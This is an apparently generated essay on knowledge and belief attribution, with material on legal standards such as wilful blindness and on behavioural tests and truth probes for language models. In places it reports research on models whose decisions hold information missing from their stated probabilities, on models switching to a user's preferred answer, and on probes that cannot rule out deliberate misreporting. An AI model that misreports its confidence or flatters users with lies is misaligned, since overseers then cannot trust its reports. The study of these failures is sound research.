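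One common reply is to give up the rule that a person who rationally believes several claims may also rationally believe that all of them are true. Silva points out that risk accumulates, so twelve independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 28% chance of all being true. Another reply is to reserve belief for complete certainty, which would mean that people believe very little. Dualists hold that belief and credence are different attitudes with different roles, so no credence short of certainty automatically amounts to belief. The first reply suits an overseer best, because it lets them assess what someone believed about one account separately from what that person believed about the whole queue.

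### Bare statistics in court

Silva describes a further problem for the Lockean thesis. Sometimes the evidence makes a claim very probable, but belief still seems unjustified because the evidence is merely statistical. Legal scholars know this problem from two examples.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the gatecrasher case in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and the organiser sues one spectator for not paying, with no other evidence. That spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so the organiser should apparently win, and could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

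In the blue bus case, an unidentified bus injures someone in a town where one company runs 80% of the buses. Most people think that figure alone should not make the company liable, but they would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time. The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which the highest court of Massachusetts ruled in 1945 against a driver forced off the road by a bus. The defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on that street, but the court held that favourable mathematical chances were not enough.

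Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several explanations. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the evidence must have a suitable causal connection to the disputed fact. The colour of the bus caused the eyewitness's report, but the company's market share has no such connection to which bus was there. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher emphasise sensitivity, meaning that the evidence would probably have been different if the claim were false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have reported red, but the market share would still have been 80%. Martin Smith asks whether a mistake would need explaining. If the witness was wrong, they must have misjudged the colour or lied, but no explanation is needed if the bus was one of the other 20%.

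David Kaye argued, more practically, that a claim becomes less probable when the claimant offers only statistics even though better evidence should be available. Others accept that bare statistics can be enough, because courts already rely on DNA matches, whose force depends on how rare a genetic profile is. This objection weakens any blanket rule against statistics, but a DNA match also has the causal link that Thomson requires, since the sample came from someone's body.

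The 0.93 confidence score is individual evidence of what the account holder wrote, because their own messages caused it and the classifier would probably have scored harmless messages much lower. As evidence of a coming attack, the score is much closer to the group evidence in the gatecrasher case. Most people who write violent messages don't attack anyone, and this person could have written the same messages and received the same score without going on to attack anyone.

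### From belief to knowledge

Knowledge requires more than confident belief. A person can know only what is true, and most philosophers add that the belief must be well founded and not true by luck. People don't generally say that a lottery ticket holder knows before the draw that the ticket will lose, even if there are millions of tickets and it does lose.

In the messaging case, the classifier's output was correct. But at the base rate above, only about 1 in 750 accounts with that score contains a real threat, so anyone who formed a belief from the score alone would have been right mostly by luck. A reviewer who opened the file would have had a much better basis for a belief, because they could read the plan, see the victim's name and check whether the account holder had access to a weapon.

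Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a legal test of what a company knows, based on reliability. A procedure gets a score for how efficiently it can establish a fact, and that score is multiplied by 1 minus the procedure's error rate. The company counts as knowing the fact if the result reaches a threshold set for the legal context. Perrier also argues that the law should not treat raw confidence scores as beliefs until someone has shown that they are calibrated.

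One advantage of the proposal is that auditors can check it, but its result depends on which error rate they use. The messaging classifier misclassifies 10,009 of 1,000,000 accounts, an error rate of 1%. Since it runs almost instantly, it would score about 0.99. A court using that score could find that the company "knew" of a threat in every flagged account, although 99.1% of those accounts contain none. The relevant figure is the error rate among flagged accounts, and if auditors used it, a flag alone would not amount to knowledge.

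### Awareness of a high probability

Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists normally counts as knowing it, so criminal law does not require certainty. Some states have enacted the section almost unchanged, including Delaware in *Knowledge of high probability* (2025). Neither text gives a figure for "high", but 0.13% is not high on any reading.

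The section applies to the existence of a fact. The Code sets a stricter standard, practical certainty, for the result of a person's conduct. Awareness of a high probability can be enough for knowledge that an account contains a threat, or that its holder has already formed a plan, because these are existing facts. A death that happens because a reviewer closed the file is a result, so awareness of a 93% chance of it would probably not be enough.

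The exception for a person who "actually believes" that the fact does not exist is hard to reconcile with the view that belief is just high credence. On that view, nobody who follows the rules of probability could think a fact highly probable and also believe that it is false. The exception makes sense only if people are sometimes inconsistent or if, as dualists hold, a person can believe something while giving it low credence.

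Because the test concerns the person's own awareness, the same score can affect readers differently. A reviewer who takes 0.93 at face value believes that a threat is highly probable. A colleague who knows the base rate does not believe this, and is therefore less likely to meet the test, at least until they read the messages.

### Wilful blindness

The leading American case on wilful blindness is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where products usually lack US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's US patent. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe the patent.

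The Court held that this claim required knowledge that the induced acts infringed a patent, and that wilful blindness could satisfy the requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if two conditions are met:

1. The defendant subjectively believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it required neither a high probability nor an active effort to avoid knowing. The Court found that Pentalpha met the stricter test, and could see no reason for keeping the lawyer uninformed except to claim plausible deniability later.

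Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge". A person can think a product very probably infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't, and Kennedy saw no basis for saying that this person knows it does. He also noted that the law often counts probabilistic judgements as knowledge, so a jury might have inferred actual knowledge from the same facts. The disagreement matters for AI systems because the majority lets avoiding the facts substitute for knowing them, while Kennedy would treat avoidance only as evidence of knowledge.

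### Whether an unread score is awareness

In *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a person knows information he was given but did not read. A former Intel employee sued over risky investments in the company's retirement plans. The deadline to sue ran from when he had "actual knowledge" of the investments, and Intel argued that he had missed it because the company had sent him documents describing them or put the documents online. He testified that he had been unaware of the investments. As SCOTUSblog's *Justices unanimously side with retirement-plan participant in plain reading of "actual knowledge"* explains, the Court held that a person must "in fact have become aware" of the information. Receiving it, or being able to find it with reasonable effort, is not enough.

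The case interpreted one federal statute, and the person who had not read the documents was an individual, not a company with a duty to monitor its own systems, but its reasoning also applies to the queue. A score that nobody has seen does not make anyone aware of the account it concerns. The Court noted that the Secretary of Labor receives so many reports that treating all of them as known would be unworkable, and a service with 10,089 flags could argue the same. But the Court also allowed knowledge to be proved by circumstantial evidence, including electronic records of what someone opened. A log showing that a reviewer viewed the file for four minutes would be strong evidence against a claim that nobody knew.

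A manager who knows that about 0.9% of flags are right and that 10,089 files are waiting is aware that the queue as a whole almost certainly contains real threats. That doesn't amount to awareness that a particular account holder is dangerous, but it may be enough where the law requires only that the manager consciously disregarded a risk to users.

### Whether a high threshold is blindness

Suppose the service raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, so the 0.93 account never enters the queue. Whether this is wilful blindness depends on what the people who raised it believed and why they raised it. The threshold may also be evidence of their purpose. A manager might raise it because reviewers were spending nearly all their time on harmless accounts and a higher threshold could help them find more threats. If that manager had no suspicion about any account, he or she would meet neither of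 the Court's conditions. If the manager set the threshold carelessly high, the fault would be negligence, or recklessness if the manager knew the danger.

If a manager hears that a user is probably planning an attack and raises the threshold to keep that user's account out of the queue, the manager would meet both requirements. This resembles Pentalpha's conduct towards its lawyer, because in both cases the check still takes place but someone has made sure that it will find nothing.

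The hardest case is a manager who suspects no particular user but wants fewer alerts so that the company can later deny knowledge. The manager acts deliberately and believes that some accounts contain threats, but the probability for any given account is tiny. *Global-Tech* doesn't settle whether belief about the group is enough, because Pentalpha's suspicion concerned a single product. A prosecutor would probably do better to allege recklessness, or to argue that the fact the manager avoided learning was that there were threats on the service.

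Perrier's examples of actions that could show wilful blindness include filtering out alerts from a well-calibrated compliance model and refusing to run simple calibration checks. The availability of a simple, reliable check helps to prove that the company chose to remain ignorant, but a court applying *Global-Tech* would need separate evidence, such as an internal warning, that the company already thought the fact highly probable.

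An auditor should also check whether the choice of threshold made any difference. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With such a model, moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would change almost nothing. In the messaging case, the auditor can apply both thresholds to the stored scores and count the accounts that drop out of the queue at the higher one.

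## Attributing belief from behaviour

An outsider who cannot inspect a system's internal states can still compare its outputs in different situations. Suppose a language model reads a flagged account's messages, puts the chance of a threat at 93%, recommends calling the police and declines to bet that the account is harmless. All three outputs make sense if the model believes there is a threat. Interpretationist philosophers such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs when attributing beliefs to it makes sense of its behaviour, whatever its internal structure.

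Dennett calls the method the intentional stance. It involves assuming that a system is rational, working out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this with a chess program when they expect it to move a threatened queen. They could instead predict its moves from what the programmers built it to do (the design stance) or from the state of the hardware (the physical stance), but most players don't have that information. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

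*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a more exact definition, which the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman proposed in 2025. Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it is rational and has them. The behavioural criterion applies this definition to belief.

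### How good the predictions must be

The definition gives no figure for "sufficiently well", and a loose standard would make it empty. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that any behaviour looks rational if the agent's goals may vary with the evidence. A reviewer who closes every file that mentions football could simply want to close such files, without holding any belief about danger. They therefore let an agent's goals depend on what it does and on what is actually true, but not on the evidence it sees.

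According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, Dennett also requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Predictions based on those beliefs should hold for new cases too, because anyone can find beliefs that fit behaviour they have already seen.

Since the criterion attributes beliefs and goals together, a single output is rarely enough to establish either. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. An examiner can distinguish these explanations only by observing the agent's decisions when the stakes differ. The difference matters to an overseer because the two faults need different remedies and may come from different mistakes by the developer.

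### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder turned the definition into an experiment. They tested nine language models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- In the medical cases, the model read a profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- In the game cases, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly hold the role of werewolf and the others try to find them. It then judged whether a particular player was a werewolf.
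- In the scientific cases, it read the materials for a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and the model answered with a number, a point on a five-step scale or one of five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision with stated stakes: four gave a probability threshold for acting, four said how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, and four offered a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched the stakes across these framings, so a threshold of 20%, a missed case that is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins four points or loses one should all lead to the same choice.

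They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each kind of decision j, the formula linking z to the model's choices is:

logit P(yes to decision j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The constant α measures how readily the model answers yes, and β measures how sharply its decisions respond to z. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2. The model then answers yes half the time when z is 0.2, 4% of the time when z is 0.05, and 88% of the time when z is 0.4. If both constants doubled, the halfway point would stay at 0.2, but the model would switch more abruptly from no to yes around it. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around z itself, which puts z on the scale of a probability.

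Requiring β to be positive means that a higher z can only make a yes more likely, as one would expect of a belief. This restriction matters because a single number can encode any behaviour if the formula linking it to the answers is complicated enough.

The researchers set aside a fifth of the cases and estimated the constants from the others. For each case they had set aside, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The most capable models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing a second hidden number,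 or a more flexible curve between z and the choices, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

These scores measure improvement over guessing or over always predicting the average answer, so they do not directly show that attributing beliefs works better than treating the system as an artefact. A simple statistical formula based on age and diabetes might also predict whom a model would screen. Smolin and Wilder's best reply is a harder test. They estimated the constants in two areas and predicted decisions in the third, which a formula based on age and diabetes could not do for Werewolf. They also ran this test across the three framings. Predictions for the most capable models remained very accurate, while those for weaker models became much worse.

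For the best models, an examiner would not need all 16 answers. The stated numerical probability alone recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance available from the other answers. For example, if the full set gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, a stated probability that recovered 92.5% of the gain over chance would give 0.87. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

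Framing also had less effect on more capable models. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of thresholds or errors. Across all three framings, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to applying the threshold it was given. Smolin and Wilder don't treat such differences as proof of irrationality, since reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion.

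The paper is less clear about weak models. Its results section suggests that even these can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though perhaps not as probabilities. But its discussion says that early language models are "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs". Predictability rises gradually with capability, so any cut-off between systems with and without beliefs would be the overseer's choice.

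A high concordance also doesn't show that a model's beliefs are true, which they must be to count as knowledge. A model that consistently overestimated the risk for every elderly patient could still score very well. The experiment also covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions on a test, where the model's choices had no consequences.

### When models act against their stated confidence

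Other experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probability of future events, then asked them to bet on the same events at prices from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a warm-up with a fair coin, the market price implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads, so the right bet was on the underpriced side. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models made the right bet every time, which shows they could do the calculation.

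With real forecasts, no model bet on the side favoured by its own stated confidence more than 79% of the time. Some strong models, including the GPT models, bet on the opposite side in most cases. The models saw the market price only when betting, and they might reasonably have moved their estimates towards it, since the price is evidence. Moving part of the way could explain smaller bets, but it would not normally change which side was the better bet.

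The same models also used a search tool inconsistently. The researchers told them that the tool gave reliable answers and that they should use it only when unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, they sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended answers they had been unsure of. A model's calibration only weakly predicted how consistently it acted, with an average correlation of 0.17.

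*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence contained useful information about whether their answers were right, but the models kept answering even when heavy penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain.

Yamin and colleagues looked for a subtler mismatch, between the probabilities models state and the decisions they make. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to either give a diagnosis or decline to. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has extracted about a patient, its decision should reveal nothing more about who is ill. Suppose a model assigns 30% to a hundred patients but diagnoses the condition in forty of them. If those forty turn out to be ill more often than the other sixty, the decisions contained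 information that the 30% left out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. Using the decision as well as the stated probability to predict the true diagnosis reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, compared with 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Decisions clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, and the other six were compatible with a weak relationship.

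The test could help an overseer who has a log of a system's decisions and the low probability of danger that the system stated. If the decisions tracked the danger better than the stated probability did, the system was using information that it left out of its report.

### Incoherent probabilities

Other experiments compare a model's probabilities with one another instead of with its actions. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) examined how models revise their probabilities when they receive evidence. They judged the revisions against Bayes' rule, the method used in the base-rate calculation for the messaging service.

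Chen and colleagues call a model's deviation from Bayes' rule the information processing gap. Some ways of having a model revise its probabilities came close to Bayes' rule, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on tasks than exact Bayesian calculation did. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so applying Bayes' rule to them correctly can produce worse answers. A departure from Bayes' rule is therefore weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

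Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models' probabilities were coherent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. For example, an agent that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for tickets that each return $1 if their outcome happens. It would spend $1.10 and get back at most $1. The researchers looked for Dutch books both across separate chats and within a single chat. They also checked whether the models followed Bayes' rule when updating on evidence. The models generally did not, but they came much closer when they could reason at length and run code.

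### How far the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers ask different questions. Smolin and Wilder estimate how each model converts its degree of belief into a decision, while Pal and colleagues take the stated confidence at face value and calculate the best bet from it. A model that consistently states 60% confidence but acts as if it were 40% would be highly predictable in the first experiment and inconsistent in the second. Similarly, someone may say they are "90% sure" whenever they feel fairly confident, and a friend who knows this can predict their choices very well.

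The failures that Yamin and colleagues found are also compatible with the later results. A statistical test can reliably detect a small gap, and for the strongest models the gap was small. Smolin and Wilder, the second of whom also worked on the earlier paper, ran a similar check on z and found that capable models' decisions contained little information about the true answer beyond what z already captured.

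Newer models account for some of the difference. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 models and three small open models, all older than GPT-5.6 Terra. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more coherently. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. *BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) found that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from evidence but did not reliably make better predictions from those facts.

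The bets on the wrong side are harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results, because rescaling cannot turn a bet against an event into a bet for it. GPT-4o's stated confidence predicted its bets poorly. Yet when the researchers gave each model two different goals for the same wager, its bets agreed about 90% of the time, so the betting was far from random. The bets may have reflected a belief that the stated confidence failed to capture, or a habit unrelated to any belief about the event. Pal and colleagues consider it plausible both that their measures of confidence were faulty and that the models had no fixed confidence to measure.

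An overseer therefore has to apply the behavioural criterion to a particular model and a particular kind of task. GPT-5.6 Terra's stated probabilities are good evidence of what it would do when screening patients, but an auditor would need a new test before relying on stated probabilities from an older model that places bets.

### Thermostats, lookup tables and role-play

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 20°C. Someone could predict this perfectly by supposing that it wants the room at 20°C and believes the room is too cold. If successful prediction were enough for belief, the thermostat would have beliefs. Dennett's comparison avoids this result because "it closes a switch below 20°C" is simpler and predicts the same behaviour, so attributing belief adds nothing to the prediction.

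A lookup table is a more serious problem. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would behave like an intelligent speaker, so by the behavioural criterion it would have the same beliefs, although it only retrieves stored text. Many philosophers take this to show that behaviour alone can't settle whether something has beliefs.

One common reply, that nobody could build such a machine, works for open conversation but not for narrow tasks. Even for messages of 100 tokens, with 50,000 possible tokens at each position, the table would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows. Smolin and Wilder's kidney profiles, however, have only 12 entries. If each entry had five possible values, there would be about 244 million profiles, and a table with the answers to all 16 questions would need about 3.9 billion rows, which would fit on an ordinary disk.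 If someone filled it with GPT-5.6 Terra's answers, it would match GPT-5.6 Terra on the kidney cases but fail as soon as an examiner changed the subject to Werewolf. Predictions across different areas are therefore better evidence of belief than a high score in one. An overseer who finds such a table should ask who filled it in and what they knew.

Role-play raises a different difficulty. If a user tells a model to play a character who believes that the Earth is flat, assuming that the model believes this will predict most of what it writes. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats language models as simulators of discourse and task performance, and warns against taking fluent style as evidence of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations.

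An examiner could look for such dispositions by asking the character to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the route follows a globe, the best prediction is that the model treats the Earth as round and is pretending otherwise. If the model uses a flat map for every route, calculation and bet in the conversation, the behavioural criterion can't distinguish its performance from belief. Yamin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their tests could not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent. This limit also matters for the MASK honesty test, which identifies lies by comparing a model's statements with beliefs that examiners elicit from the model itself.

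### A classifier with one kind of output

The behavioural criterion can barely be applied to the messaging classifier. Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from some of a model's answers and check it against the others, but a classifier that outputs only a score has no other answers. An examiner could set z equal to 0.93 and fit the score perfectly, but would have nothing left to predict.

Including the flag doesn't help. The score predicts the flag with a concordance of 1, higher than for any language model in the experiment, but only because the service set a threshold at 0.90.

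An auditor could gather more evidence of what the classifier responds to by editing the messages. Removing the victim's name, for instance, should lower the score, while paraphrasing should hardly change it. For the simple classifier described earlier, though, the weighted sum predicts every score exactly, and attributing beliefs to the classifier makes the prediction no easier. A large neural network has no such short description, but predicting its scores still doesn't require assumptions about what it wants or how it would act.

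On this criterion, the maker is probably right that its classifier believes nothing. That claim would be much harder to defend if the service replaced the classifier with a language model that read the messages, summarised them for staff, ranked the queue and decided when to recommend calling the police. An examiner could then infer a degree of belief from the summaries and rankings and test whether it predicted the recommendations. In either case, whether the service as an organisation knew about the threat is a separate question.

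### Weights, conversation or persona

Even when attributing a belief to a language model predicts its behaviour well, it isn't obvious what holds the belief. It could be the weights (the numbers fixed by training), a single conversation, or a persona, such as a character described in the instructions. Millions of conversations can run on the same weights, and the text of each may contain evidence that the others lack. A persona can appear in many conversations. Smolin and Wilder suggest comparing these candidates by how well evidence from one part of a model's behaviour predicts another part.

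They tried this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, they had the model write five passages of reasoning about the question without asking for a number. They then returned to the end of each passage five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than those that followed different passages about the same case. Differences between passages typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a case.

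If the estimates for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimates that shared a passage of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7. Two conversations with the same model weights and patient profile can therefore reach different beliefs just because randomly chosen words led their reasoning in different directions.

The weights still affect a model's answers. In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder asked all 16 questions after each passage and predicted some answers from others. Answers from a different passage about the same case were usually useful predictors, but answers from the same passage were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin. Filbry and colleagues used two settings, separate chats and a single chat. Coherent answers across separate chats would point to one set of probabilities in the weights, while coherence within a single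 chat could be specific to that conversation.

The beliefs expressed in a conversation can also change as it continues. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when models answered multiple-choice questions repeatedly, the probabilities of their answers drifted at first and then settled. An examiner who asks only once, early on, may record a belief that would not have lasted.

Smolin and Wilder's method would extend to personas, although they did not test it on them. An examiner could give a model the same persona in many conversations and check whether answers from one predict answers in another better than answers from a different persona do. A company's product may contain another candidate, the combination of a model and a memory file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town that store their observations and goals as sentences in a memory file, which a language model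 consults to plan their actions. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agent went around the town inviting the other residents. Its plans lasted longer than any single call to the language model, so the model and memory file together predict its behaviour better than the weights alone.

These distinctions determine what evidence an auditor needs. Asking a fresh copy of a model about the flagged account would show what its weights tend to produce, but not necessarily what the model concluded in the original conversation. To test that, the auditor would have to give the same version of the model the full text of the conversation, including any hidden reasoning, and question it repeatedly from that point, as Smolin and Wilder did. If the provider kept only the final answer, the auditor no longer has the passage of reasoning that accounted for about half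 of the variation in their experiment.

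## Attributing belief from internal representations

A lookup table filled with GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to the kidney questions would pass the behavioural test on those questions. The table would contain sixteen separate entries for each patient, and changing one would not affect the other fifteen. No single state represents the patient as ill and produces all the answers. On the representational view, a system believes something only if it has an internal state that carries that content and uses that state to produce its outputs, so the table has no beliefs about the patient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view.

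Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism by which a language model tags a sentence as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and then uses the tag to work out what to write. They argue that behaviour is weaker evidence of belief in models than in people, because a researcher can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can read every number inside a model, change any of them and run it again from the same starting point. Later behavioural experiments by Smolin and Wilder weaken the claim about behaviour for the most capable models, but not the point about access to a model's internals.

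Sceptics object that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system comes to do it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could also help a model predict text, though experiments are needed to show whether any model does this.

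### How researchers build a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, in this case truth, from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure:

1. They collect statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false counterparts.
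2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations of one layer at the final full stop, where the model can draw on the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, each recording contains 4,096 numbers, and there are 32 layers to choose from.
3. They subtract the average recording and fit a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.
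4. They test the weights on new statements, including statements of other kinds.

If h is the recording, μ the average recording and w the list of weights, the probe's output is:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here σ is the sigmoid function that also produced the messaging classifier's score. If a layer had only two numbers, a centred recording of (1.0, 0.5) and weights of (2, −1) would give 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid converts to 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call this direction a truth direction. The 0.82 is the output of the researchers' instrument, so it isn't necessarily the model's own degree of belief.

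Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A score near 0 means the probe consistently ranks false statements above true ones.

### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for when a representation found by a probe counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

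- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on subjects where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically and don't change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

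One proposed requirement for attributing belief to an internal representation is accuracy, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Many probes meet this standard on familiar tests. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), every probe scored at least 0.997 on one set of questions, and the best scored between 0.904 and 0.925 on the hardest set. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) added statements that were neither true nor false, and found that probes that could only answer "true" or "false" often confidently classified them as one or the other.

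In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, or probes, on the activations that true and false statements produced. They relied only on the probes' accuracy, which was high on new statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that the data included no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes had found something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences.

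Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that was almost perfect on plain facts about cities scored close to 0 on negated ones. These layers may represent that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the plain facts worked on both kinds of sentence. A probe can therefore fail the coherence standard at one layer and meet it at another, even with the same accuracy on plain facts.

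Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to use coherence on its own in 2022. They searched for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1, without telling the probe which statements were true. Coherence can be checked without knowing the truth. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, though nobody knows which. But many properties besides truth have the same structure. "Most Westerners believe this" also tends to hold for a claim or for its negation, but not both. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method, too, failed when they rephrased sentences with negations.

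Later probes did better. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them, though consistent truth directions appeared only in the more capable models. The paper warns that such probes probably capture a mixture of objective fact and widely accepted human opinion. The two are hard to separate because researchers need statements with settled answers to train and test a probe. That rules out statements about free will or the economy in 2050, although an overseer might well want to know what a model believes about them.

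### Whether a probe works on new subjects

An overseer will usually want to use a probe on material that differs from its training examples, so it matters whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and worked well on the other four.

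The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer as lies and compared them with cases in which it kept its original answer. Part of the failure came from the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70B base model but only 0.62 in the chat version.

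Other researchers have found that probes transfer poorly even between ordinary sets of questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that models probably have several irreconcilable, task-dependent representations of truth. Ying and colleagues disagree, because a probe they trained on all their subjects together did well on all of them. A general truth direction can exist even if training on one subject doesn't find it. This is a good answer to the claim that no such direction exists, but it is of limited help to an auditor, because joint training requires labelled examples from every subject, and an auditor investigating an unfamiliar kind of case may have none.

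Better training data can help probes transfer to new questions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) added the word "True" or "False" to three small models' answers to trivia questions and trained probes to detect whether the added word was correct. They balanced the four combinations of right or wrong answer and "True" or "False", so the probes could not rely on an answer's length or style. Without further training, these probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set of questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, which covered obscure subjects. For one model, a conventional probe's score fell from 0.77 on the original questions to 0.54 on the obscure ones, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This is progress, but a probe that ranks a true answer above a false one 65% of the time is poor evidence about any single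 answer.

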